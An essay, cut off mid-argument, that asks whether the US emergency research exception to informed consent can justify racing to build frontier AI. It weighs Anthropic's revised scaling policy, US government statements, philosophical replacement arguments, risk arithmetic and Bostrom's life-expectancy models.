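# Whether the AI race resembles an emergency that excuses research without consent

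## What the emergency research exception allows and why

Researchers who want to test a treatment on people ordinarily need informed consent, which is permission given freely by a competent person who knows the study's purpose, its risks and the alternatives. In the United States, the emergency research exception (section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 21 CFR 50.24) is a narrow departure from that requirement. It lets a trial enrol emergency patients without consent if the trial meets a list of conditions. Some people defend the fast development of artificial intelligence (AI) with a similar argument. They hold that rivals are close behind, or that people are already dying of conditions AI might cure, so there is no time to ask everyone exposed to the risk, or no point in asking them. Whether the similarity is more than superficial depends on the medical rule's contents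 and the reasons people thought it justified.

Suppose a man's heart stops while he waits for a bus. He loses consciousness almost at once, and the ambulance crew has only a few minutes to help him. Researchers have a new device that revived more animals than the standard method did. To learn whether it works in people, they must try it on people in his condition and compare the results with those of the standard method. He cannot agree to take part. His wife might be able to consent for him as his legally authorized representative (a person the law allows to consent for a patient who cannot), but she is at work and the crew does not know his name. By the time anyone reaches her, it will be too late for the device to help him. The researchers could not have asked him a week earlier either, because nobody knew he would be the one to collapse.

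A trial that required consent would enrol hardly any patients in a life-threatening emergency. *Research Without Consent* (Biros, 2003) describes work by Hsieh and colleagues on patients in cardiac arrest. Very few had a representative whom doctors could reach in time, and the relatives who were present were often too distraught to give meaningful consent. Biros also describes a trial of a blood substitute for people in shock from severe bleeding, in which researchers obtained advance consent for 6 of 112 patients. The systematic review *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* reports that 2.6 per cent of subjects in a British intensive care trial were able to consent.

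Relying on the few who can consent also distorts the result. A study of cooling the body after severe head injury at first required permission from relatives, and it missed many minority patients whose family and friends had no telephone. According to Biros, the imbalance disappeared once the government waived the requirement.

All this matters more because often nobody knows whether the usual treatments for emergency patients work. The American Medical Association (AMA) says in its code of ethics that emergency medicine often relies on standard interventions that nobody has scientifically evaluated for emergency use. The crew at the bus stop will treat the man without his consent anyway, as emergency crews do every day. A strict consent rule for research would therefore not protect him from unproven treatment. He would get it outside a trial, and doctors would know no more when they treated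 the next patient.

### What the regulation requires

An institutional review board is the committee that must approve a study on people before it starts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the board may approve a trial without consent only if it "finds and documents" that every listed condition is met, and only if a licensed physician with no other part in the trial agrees.

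The first condition is that patients must be in a life-threatening situation, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and valid scientific evidence must be needed to determine whether the intervention is safe and effective. This excludes painful but survivable injuries and deadly conditions for which doctors already have a good treatment. The exception also lapses if the evidence already favours the new treatment, because doctors should then simply use it. Researchers call the required uncertainty clinical equipoise, meaning that nobody has yet shown either treatment to be better. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, wrote the rule and explained it in a preamble, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996). The FDA observed there that investigators nearly always hope the new treatment will prove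 better, and that they can still be in equipoise so long as they recognise that they do not yet know it will.

Next, consent must be out of reach, for three reasons that must all be true at once:

- The patients cannot consent because of their medical condition.
- The treatment has to start before consent from their representatives is feasible.
- There is no reasonable way to identify in advance the people likely to become eligible.

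Each reason rules out a different way of getting consent. If the patient is awake and lucid, the researchers must ask him. If he is unconscious but his wife is in the waiting room and there is an hour to spare, they must ask her. If the trial concerns a complication that threatens a known group, such as people already in hospital for a particular operation, they must ask members of that group before the emergency happens. Biros reports that the FDA's most common reason for rejecting applications in the rule's early years was that somebody could have given consent.

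The list does not include people who would refuse consent. During the public comment period, the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to American Indians and Alaska Natives, distinguished families who are hard to reach, for example because they have no telephone, from families who are easy to reach but refuse because they distrust research. A waiver helps the first group, who would otherwise lose access to the trial. Applied to the second group, it would enrol people against their will, and the burden would fall on the communities with most reason for distrust. The FDA agreed. It said it would not consider a rule that allowed a waiver where "if consent were requested, it would be refused", because such a rule would violate ethical principles. The exception therefore depends on researchers being unable to ask for consent, and it does not cover those who avoid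 asking because they fear a refusal.

The third condition is the prospect of direct benefit, meaning evidence that the study treatment may help the person who receives it and not only later patients. This condition requires that the patient's situation call for intervention, that animal and other preclinical studies support the potential for benefit to the individual, and that the risks be reasonable given what doctors know about the condition, the standard treatment and the proposed one.

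A critic of the draft rule asked how a patient's condition could "necessitate" a randomized trial when half the patients may get a placebo or the old treatment, since a placebo can never be necessary to preserve anyone's life. The FDA answered that the word describes the relation between the patient and the treatment. The patient needs something better than the inadequate treatment doctors have, and a promising candidate exists, but nobody knows enough about it to give it to everyone. A patient who gets the standard treatment is no worse off than if there had been no study. This is a good reply, but it depends on the control patient still getting the ordinary care he would have received without the trial. Biros notes that in these trials a placebo normally comes on top of standard care. Researchers who want to withhold standard care to see whether it works at all must clearly justify the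 need.

The agency also counted only benefits to the patient. Investigators must be able to say honestly that the treatment is at least promising for the patient. A project that would benefit only science, future generations or the community would not qualify, however large the benefit.

The study must also be one that researchers could not practicably carry out without the waiver. This condition concerns the trial as a whole, whereas the earlier one concerned the individual patient. The regulation does not set a share of patients who must be unable to consent before a trial counts as impracticable. Boards have to judge whether a trial would be impracticable without the waiver or only slow, which leaves room for disagreement.

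The investigators must also use scientific evidence to define the therapeutic window, the period after onset in which a treatment can still work. They must commit to trying to contact a representative for each patient within that window and, where feasible, to asking for consent before they proceed. The FDA added this provision after a commenter proposed it. It lets an outsider check the claim of urgency against evidence. If the evidence shows that a drug works up to six hours after an injury, the researchers have hours to look for a relative, and they can't skip the search because of a general sense that time is short. They must also report their efforts to the board.

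Even a trial that expects to enrol almost everyone without consent must have an approved consent procedure and document ready for the occasional patient or relative who can give consent. The regulation also requires additional protections. The researchers must consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from, and must publicly disclose the plans, risks and expected benefits before the trial and the results after it. An independent committee must monitor the data. If no legally authorized representative is available, the investigators must try, where feasible, to reach another family member within the therapeutic window and ask whether he or she objects.

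The rule also requires that someone tell the patient, or a representative or relative, at the earliest feasible opportunity that he is in a trial and may leave it at any time without penalty. If he dies first, the family should still learn of the trial. The sponsor must file a separate application with the FDA for any such trial, even if the agency has already cleared the drug for other studies. When a review board rejects a trial, it must give its written findings to the sponsor, who must pass them on to the FDA and to any other board considering a substantially equivalent study.

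The regulation requires the board to find that each condition is met, so strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. If a drug is promising, the patients are dying and current treatment is poor, but relatives can usually reach the bedside within the treatment window, the researchers need the relatives' consent. If nobody can be asked and every minute counts, but the animal studies are missing, the board must refuse the trial. It must also refuse a trial that would save thousands of future patients but offer nothing to the ones enrolled. This distinguishes the rule from a general weighing of harms and benefits. It is also why a partial resemblance to the medical emergency proves little, since many situations are urgent or involve people who are hard to ask.

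### The halt of 1993 and the rule of 1996

For years before the exception existed, resuscitation researchers in the United States used what they called deferred consent, treating the patient first and asking the patient or the family for consent afterwards. In August 1993 the Office for Protection from Research Risks, which then oversaw federal research ethics, told review boards to stop all such studies. Biros traces the order to several causes. Press reports had revealed that government researchers exposed patients to radiation without their knowledge in the 1940s and 1950s, and President Clinton had ordered a review of the consent rules. In April 1993 the FDA had shut down a trial of a new method of cardiopulmonary resuscitation that had been enrolling patients for more than a year. The most likely trigger was a query from the University of Nebraska, whose review board had approved a head-injury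 trial with deferred consent and then challenged the existing regulations as too restrictive for emergency research.

Resuscitation research largely stopped. A coalition of emergency and critical care researchers drew up recommendations, the agencies held a public forum in January 1995, and the FDA published a proposal that September. The proposal drew about 90 comments, 16 of which opposed waiving consent under any circumstances. The final rule appeared on 2 October 1996 and took effect on 1 November, 39 months after the halt began.

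The FDA did not bring back deferred consent. It argued that agreement after the fact is not consent, because the person never had an opportunity to prevent the treatment. The new rule is more candid because it states that the patient has not consented and sets out the conditions under which the trial can go ahead anyway.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, issued a companion waiver on the same day for research that the FDA does not regulate, such as comparisons of existing emergency techniques. HHS's *Emergency research informed consent requirements*, a letter of 31 October 1996 to research institutions, sets out practically the same conditions. The waiver covers research on children, but not research involving prisoners, pregnant women, fetuses or in vitro fertilization, for which special rules apply. A separate waiver was necessary because trials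 on people close to death can seldom meet the standard for the ordinary waiver in the Common Rule, the general federal regulation on human research. The ordinary waiver is open only to studies of minimal risk, as Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* explains.

Use of the exception began slowly. By June 2002 the public docket listed only four applications, although officials suggested to Biros that the true number might be as high as 20. The review *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* reports more than 40 trials with more than 40,000 patients over 25 years, for conditions including cardiac arrest, septic shock, stroke and traumatic brain injury. That is a modest total for American emergency medicine over that period, and it fits the agency's stated expectation that researchers would use the procedure infrequently.

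### Why proceeding without consent can be right

The 16 opponents had a serious case. They argued that consent is the main protection research subjects have, and cited the radiation experiments and Nazi Germany as examples of what can happen without it. Some added that a person who objects to such research has no sure way to stay out of it.

The FDA replied by citing the Belmont Report, the statement of research ethics that a US national commission wrote in the 1970s. Under the report, respect for persons requires treating people who can decide for themselves as autonomous and protecting people whose capacity to decide is reduced. Unconscious patients are in the second group, and the added safeguards are meant to protect them. The agency explicitly contrasted their situation with litigation over radiation research in Cincinnati, which concerned a failure to inform competent people. It could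 offer only partial remedies for the complaint about opting out, such as medical bracelets that record a refusal. That leaves a real gap in the defence, since few people will ever hear of the bracelets. In the rule's favour, the same gap exists in ordinary emergency care, where doctors also treat strangers whose wishes they do not know.

A fuller justification came in 2010 from Emily Largent, David Wendler, Ezekiel Emanuel and Franklin Miller, who belonged to the bioethics department of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's *Informed Consent*, the department's summary of its own work, describes their consent substitute model as a set of safeguards to protect participants' autonomy and well-being while valuable research goes forward. The model starts from the question of what consent is for. If it exists to protect autonomy and well-being, and a patient cannot give it, then researchers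 may proceed when other arrangements protect the same two things. The paper *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* sets out the five conditions:

1. *Responsiveness.* The experimental treatment addresses an urgent medical need of the patients themselves.
2. *Comparable risk-benefit ratio.* The balance of risk and benefit is favourable, and at least as favourable as that of the available alternatives and of the control treatment, if there is one.
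3. *No conflicting preferences.* There is no compelling reason to think that taking part conflicts with the patients' values or interests.
4. *Minimal net risks.* Procedures that serve only the research, such as extra blood samples, together pose no more than minimal risk.
5. *Prompt consent.* Researchers seek consent for whatever remains of the study as soon as possible.

Three of these conditions protect the patient's well-being. If a trial responds to his need, compares well with the alternatives and adds almost no risk for the sake of science, joining it is a reasonable bet for him, and a doctor who cared only about him could accept it. The conditions on preferences and prompt consent protect his autonomy less completely, because having no reason to think a stranger would object is weaker than having his agreement. Evidence about what such patients think can make up for a little of this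 weakness. Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, in *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, found general approval among patients and relatives, including the bereaved, in a Dutch resuscitation trial. General approval still leaves some people who disapprove, and the model relies on asking each survivor soon afterwards to limit the wrong done to them.

Advocates of the model believe the five conditions work only in combination. The review *Navigating ethical challenges of conducting randomized clinical trials on COVID-19* describes them together as an ethical substitute for informed consent.

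The American regulation only partly matches the model. Section 50.24 has close counterparts to the model's conditions on responsiveness and on comparing risks and benefits, but it sets no separate limit on the risk from procedures done purely for research. It requires someone to inform the patient after enrolment and tell him that he may leave, whereas the model and the AMA would have researchers ask for his consent to continue. Other official documents differ more from the model. Langlois, Armstrong and Siriwardena checked national and international laws, regulations and guidelines against the five conditions and found only one document that met them all. They also found significant disparity among the documents, particularly between national and international ones, and suggested that it may have held back international collaboration on emergency research. They recommended more specific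 provisions on emergency research in the two international texts that researchers use most, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki and the Guideline for Good Clinical Practice of the International Council for Harmonisation. The model is therefore a proposal about what the rules ought to contain, not a summary of what governments have agreed. The differences among the documents don't show that the reasons are bad, but they are grounds for not treating any one country's list as definitive.

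In *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?*, Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller (2016) address the broader question of when research with competent adults may proceed without consent. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential" for such research, yet regulations allow exceptions, and in their view nobody had offered a general justification for them. They propose that research without consent is permissible if obtaining consent is impracticable and the research either stands to infringe no right of the participants or infringes a right only in a minor way that is outweighed by the research's expected social value.

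Both grounds require that obtaining consent be impracticable, so neither excuses a researcher who could ask but prefers not to. Social value counts only under the second ground, where it can outweigh a minor infringement of people's rights but not a grave one, however much society stands to gain. The account doesn't settle which rights people have against exposure to risk, or how large a risk must be before the infringement stops being minor. Those questions are easy enough to answer for a study of old medical records, but much harder for research that could kill people.

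The two accounts differ on how much the benefit to society may count. Under the consent substitute model, it plays almost no role in justifying risk to the patient, whose prospects must be as good inside the trial as outside it. Gelinas and colleagues allow it to be weighed against small wrongs. Under both accounts, researchers may not seriously wrong people without their consent, even for a large benefit to others.

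### How the comparison with AI works

The regulation covers clinical investigations of products that the FDA regulates, so it has no authority over AI companies. The comparison is moral, and one can ask whether the reason for each condition in the rule also applies when a developer builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The risk at issue is catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or permanent loss of human control that falls on people who did not choose it.

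Two arguments for exposing people to AI risk without their consent invite comparison with emergency research. The race argument is that a developer or state may do so because a rival would otherwise build the AI first. The fatal-condition argument is that ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive, so a risky AI that might cure them is like surgery for a fatal illness. The race argument relies on the shortage of time in a medical emergency, and the fatal-condition argument on the patient's prospects without treatment, so one could succeed even if the other fails.

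If we compare the AI race with the reasons for the emergency exception rather than its wording, a critic cannot dismiss the AI case merely because no developer has run animal studies or filed an application for an investigational drug. Medicine uses those requirements to ensure that evidence of benefit comes before exposure, and something else might do the same for AI. But a defender cannot appeal to urgency alone, because researchers in medicine must also meet the exception's other requirements.

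Failing to meet one of these conditions is not necessarily decisive either. Most of the people whom AI might endanger are able to give or refuse consent, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the regulation or the consent substitute model, since both concern patients who cannot. But the account by Gelinas and colleagues concerns competent adults, so a defender of rapid development could still try to show that asking everyone is impracticable and that the exposure infringes none of their rights, or only a minor one.

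## The case that the AI race is an emergency

A developer makes the race argument most forcefully by first admitting the danger. It grants that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the people exposed have not agreed to the risk. But they will face such a risk whatever it does, because a less careful rival is close behind. Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not this developer takes part.
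2. If the developer stays out, the winner will probably be a rival who takes less care or has worse aims.
3. By taking part, the developer lowers the total risk to everyone, even after counting the risk from its own systems.
4. Asking everyone exposed would take longer than the rival needs to win.
5. When people already face a grave danger and there is no time to ask them, it is permissible to expose them to a smaller danger in its place.

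The developer concludes that it may go ahead without their consent.

A patient who stays out of an emergency trial still gets ordinary care, but people who refuse a careful developer are left with a rival who has not asked for their permission and will not wait for it. If that is true, the refusal seems to do them little good, and a developer that respects it may be avoiding blame at their expense. The argument requires only that the developer be safer than whoever would take its place, not that it be especially virtuous or that AI bring great benefits.

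The AI company Anthropic and the Trump administration don't cite research ethics when they argue for staying in the race, so the comparison with emergency trials is a reconstruction of their argument. Some defenders of safety-minded AI companies come closer when they compare such a company to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient, though surgeons also need consent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same image to ageing and disease.

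### Beating a worse rival and defending against one

The argument has two versions, which call for different conduct. In one, the aim is to finish first. TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an essay against racing, describes the worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, for example in China, may control the future. This version works only if finishing first stops the rival's system or makes it harmless. Otherwise, the rival could release its system six months later, and the world would have two dangerous systems.

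In the other version, the aim is defence. Suppose a hostile state is about to have an AI that finds flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids faster than engineers can repair them. The engineers will need an AI about as good to find the flaws first. They need it in time, but they don't need to win a race, and a developer could supply it to them without putting it on general sale. This version can hold even if the rival is just as careful about accidents, since the danger is a deliberate attack. But it depends on defenders being able to keep pace with attackers, and it gives no reason to build anything more capable than the defenders need.

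The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included an exception for emergencies. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy allowed the company to loosen these restrictions substantially in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a case where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible.

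That clause looks much like an emergency exception. It requires a specific and imminent danger, a remedy with some chance of working, outside consultation and disclosure, but it doesn't mention the consent of the people exposed. In a footnote elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic rejected the ordinary race argument. It said that the catastrophic risk from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

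### How Anthropic came to drop its pause pledge

Anthropic soon widened the exception so that it no longer required a rogue state. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote, while describing the policy in the executive summary as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

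So the pledge was conditional in principle, although many people took it to be unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He concedes that it was easy to get that impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Some commenters on the post were less forgiving. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them.

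Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

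Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. There is nothing wrong with preparing, since medical researchers also write their protocols before a patient collapses. But researchers may use the exception to consent only on patients who are in an emergency, so a defender of the new policy needs a way to tell when the AI emergency has begun.

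Part of an answer is in the appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If Anthropic has a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If all its rivals at that level can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. It has therefore kept its freedom to proceed when a close rival is careless. The appendix is still in the table of contents of version 3.4, the July revision.

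The policy also covers decisions that rest on comparison with rivals. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks other developers unavoidably impose. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must approve the report. People exposed to the risk would benefit from learning about it, but they would have no say in the decision.

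Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the new policy. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. Karnofsky thought that meeting the security standards many people expected under the old policy could require a pause of years. These difficulties don't justify going ahead by themselves, because a company without rivals would have reason to wait until its safeguards were ready. They are a reason to proceed only if a worse developer would use the delay to advance.

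Karnofsky thinks that if one company paused unilaterally, some companies not far behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity, and it would probably help them raise money and recruit. He denies that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. If he is right, these rivals may not want even an agreement that bound everyone, which would strengthen the claim that someone will build the technology anyway. However, he believes a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and in February 2026 he did not think that catastrophic risk from existing systems was high.

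Karnofsky had once hoped for a clearer trigger. In 2023 he worked on the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR proposed that a company might continue past its own safety limits if other developers posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now says he would tone down that language. He expects a long grey zone in which a company can't show that the risk is low and can't persuade others that it is high. This worry is realistic, and it makes the race harder to call an emergency. Doctors can tell when a heart has stopped, but a developer in this grey zone may never reach a point at which outsiders would agree that the exception applies.

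Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a pledge Anthropic would not keep. They also point out that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

### The American government's reasons for racing

The United States government applies a version of the argument to countries. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow down jointly and said voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. President Donald Trump refused. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and added that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also said winning would help address the technology's risks, according to Republic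 World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted some safety measures but said losing the American edge to China "would be a national security threat".

These politicians mainly fear China's success, while Anthropic says it worries that developers with weak safeguards will set the pace of AI development. The two fears support different policies, because a government that fears Chinese superiority has a reason to race even against a perfectly careful China. Trump's remark that winning would reduce the risks could be a loose form of the defensive argument, but he didn't explain how winning would reduce them.

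He also denied that there was much to defend against, calling the industry's warnings "a hoax" and saying that robots were not going to take over the world. The race argument is supposed to excuse a dangerous activity, and someone who thinks the activity is safe doesn't need an emergency exception. To use the argument that way, the administration would first have to accept that the danger is serious.

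David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took a position that conflicts with Anthropic's. The Straits Times quotes him telling companies that if their unreleased models were scary enough, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks meant permission to stop, not the public's permission to continue. But if he is right that any company can choose restraint, no company can use the lack of a joint agreement as an excuse. Anthropic would answer that it can stop, but that stopping alone would make nobody safer.

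### Whether it matters that someone else would do it

That answer relies on the idea that an act is excusable if the harm would happen anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this idea in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He distinguished the claim that my contribution is too small to matter from the claim that someone else will do it if I don't.

Glover answered the claim about small contributions by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The next week they feel uneasy, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, but the bowls still end up empty. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. A developer that says its work speeds up the race only imperceptibly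 is in much the same position as the bandits.

The replacement argument is harder to dismiss. If a scientist turns down a job developing weapons and an equally able scientist takes it, the refusal does not reduce the number of weapons. Glover thought this mattered for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, although side effects, such as the refusal's influence on other people, also count.

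Some people who fear extinction from AI still defend certain AI companies because those companies have rivals. They agree that a company with no rivals would be reckless to build a system that might kill everyone, because it could remove the danger by stopping. But if a company with rivals stops, it may change only who builds the system, whereas a murderer who holds back spares the victim. Their opponents answer that you may not murder someone just because others are planning to and you would be slightly less likely to succeed. They also argue that a company that gave up a business worth billions because it feared human extinction might frighten governments and its rivals' employees into taking the danger seriously. Karnofsky expects that today such a company would mostly look deluded. No company has done this, so neither prediction about how people would react has been tested.

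Derek Parfit gave the main philosophical reply to the excuse that others would carry on anyway in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether he died, so if that were an excuse, neither would have acted wrongly. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Suppose three AI developers can each truthfully say that the other two would carry on without them. That doesn't excuse all three, because the danger would end if they all stopped.

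Parfit's reply works best against a developer who makes things no better. In the strongest race argument, the developer does make things better, which is closer to a case Bernard Williams described in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the research harder. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do.

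Either way, George's case concerns his own conduct. Someone could accept that he may take the job but deny that he may test the weapons on people who have not consented.

### When joining lowers the risk

Whether a careful firm would reduce the risk of catastrophe by joining the AI race depends partly on arithmetic. In an invented example, a rival working alone carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. The careful firm's system carries a 10 per cent risk, and the firm has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first if it joins. Assuming for the moment that only the first system matters, joining brings the total risk down to 14 per cent (60 per cent of 10 plus 40 per cent of 20), which looks like a clear improvement.

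But competition may lead both the rival and the careful firm to cut their testing short. If racing adds five percentage points to each firm's risk, the total risk rises to 19 per cent, which is still lower than if the careful firm had stayed out, but only by one point.

Now suppose that, without competition, the rival would have tested its system longer and carried only a 15 per cent risk. Racing raises that risk to 20 per cent and the careful firm's to 15 per cent, as before, so in this case joining the race makes things worse.

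| Assumption | Risk if the firm stays out | Risk if the firm joins |
|---|---|---|
| Racing adds no risk | 20% | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14% |
| Racing adds five points to each | 20% | 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19% |
| Racing adds five points, and the rival alone would carry 15% | 15% | 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17% |

Joining the race lowers the total risk only if racing adds less risk than a certain limit. That limit is the firm's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the rival's risk when left alone and the firm's risk at its own pace. Suppose the firm has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent risk at its own pace. If the rival's risk is 20 per cent, the limit is 0.6 × 10, or six percentage points, so an extra five is tolerable. If the rival's risk is 15 per cent, the limit falls to three points, and an extra five is too many.

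In this example, whether the firm should join the race depends on how dangerous the rival would be if nobody were chasing it. If total risk is all that counts, the firm should join when that danger is above about 18.3 per cent and stay out otherwise. Nobody can observe that danger once the race is on, and a firm that wants to compete has an incentive to guess high.

The firm may also overestimate how safe its own system would be. In the case where joining cut the risk from 20 to 19 per cent, the gain disappears if the firm's system, built at its own pace, would carry a risk of 12 per cent instead of 10, because the total risk rises to 20.2 per cent. The gain also disappears if the firm's chance of winning is 50 per cent instead of 60.

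The case also depends heavily on the assumption that only the first system matters. If both developers finish, and each system could independently cause a catastrophe, then risks of 10 and 20 per cent combine to 28 per cent, even without any pressure from racing. The careful firm therefore has to do more than finish first. It has to prevent the rival's system from being a danger, or defend people against it.

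TIME's essay has a good illustration of a mistake a firm might make. A crowd stands on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. If Bob would have walked, that person should compare his own sprint with Bob walking, not with Bob sprinting.

### What a lower total would leave unproved

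Suppose the most favourable figures are correct, and joining the race cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 14. Now suppose an operation would cut a patient's risk of death by the same amount. That would be an excellent reason to offer her the operation, but if she is awake, the surgeon must still ask for her consent, and she may refuse.

To excuse the lack of consent, a defender of racing would have to show that asking people is not feasible, not just that it would be slow or expensive or that they would probably say no. The FDA refused to consider a waiver for people who would have declined if asked, and a developer who expects the public to refuse has a weak case for claiming there is no time to ask.

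The defender would also need to compare all the options, since setting 14 per cent against 20 assumes that the firm can only join the race or leave it to the rival. If a third option carries less risk, exposing the public by joining the race is no longer the lesser danger. It would matter too whether the firm had helped create the race it now cites as its excuse.

The remaining risk is also a 14 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Gelinas and colleagues let social value outweigh only minor infringements of people's rights. A defender who relies on their account would have to argue that replacing a larger danger with a smaller one infringes nobody's rights. That is easier to believe if the larger danger was certain than if it was the firm's own forecast. In an emergency trial, a review board and an independent physician check the researchers' claims. The racing developer would need a comparably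 independent party to check its estimates of its own risk and its rival's.

Finally, an emergency excuses acting without consent only while it lasts. For an ambulance crew that may be minutes, but an AI race can go on for years, so a defender of the research would have to explain why nobody could start asking for consent during that time.

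## The case that humanity already has a fatal condition

Even a developer with no competitors could make the fatal-condition argument that everyone now alive will die, most from ageing and disease, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom (2026) makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, using an explicit medical comparison and a series of mathematical models.

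Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal cardiac event that gradually rises. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, used by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, because he argues that humanity is not safe if it declines to play. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it, and he puts the toll of leaving humanity's condition untreated at 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes.

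He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. On this view, extinction is the early death of about eight billion people who were going to die anyway. Counting later generations would add the loss of everyone who would have lived after them.

The restriction brings the argument closer to medicine. A surgeon weighs a patient's risks against that patient's possible benefits, and the FDA counts only benefits to the people enrolled in an emergency trial. Under Bostrom's argument, the public could gain something many would want for themselves, whereas under the race argument they would trade a larger danger for a smaller one.

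### How a 97 per cent risk can raise life expectancy

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

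Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Life expectancy after the decision to launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

If life expectancy is 40 years without a launch and 1,400 years after a safe one, launching raises the average whenever the risk of universal death is below about 97 per cent. This is because 1,400 is 35 times 40, so a 1 in 35 chance of the longer life gives the same average as not launching. But the average can rise even when the most likely outcome is that everyone dies on the day of the launch. At a 90 per cent risk of that outcome, life expectancy still rises from 40 years to 140.

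The limit falls sharply if the benefit is smaller. Bostrom also considers a case where success gives people 60 more years of life instead of 40, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat. Launching then raises life expectancy only if the risk is below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

His general formula allows for a change in the quality of life as well as its length:

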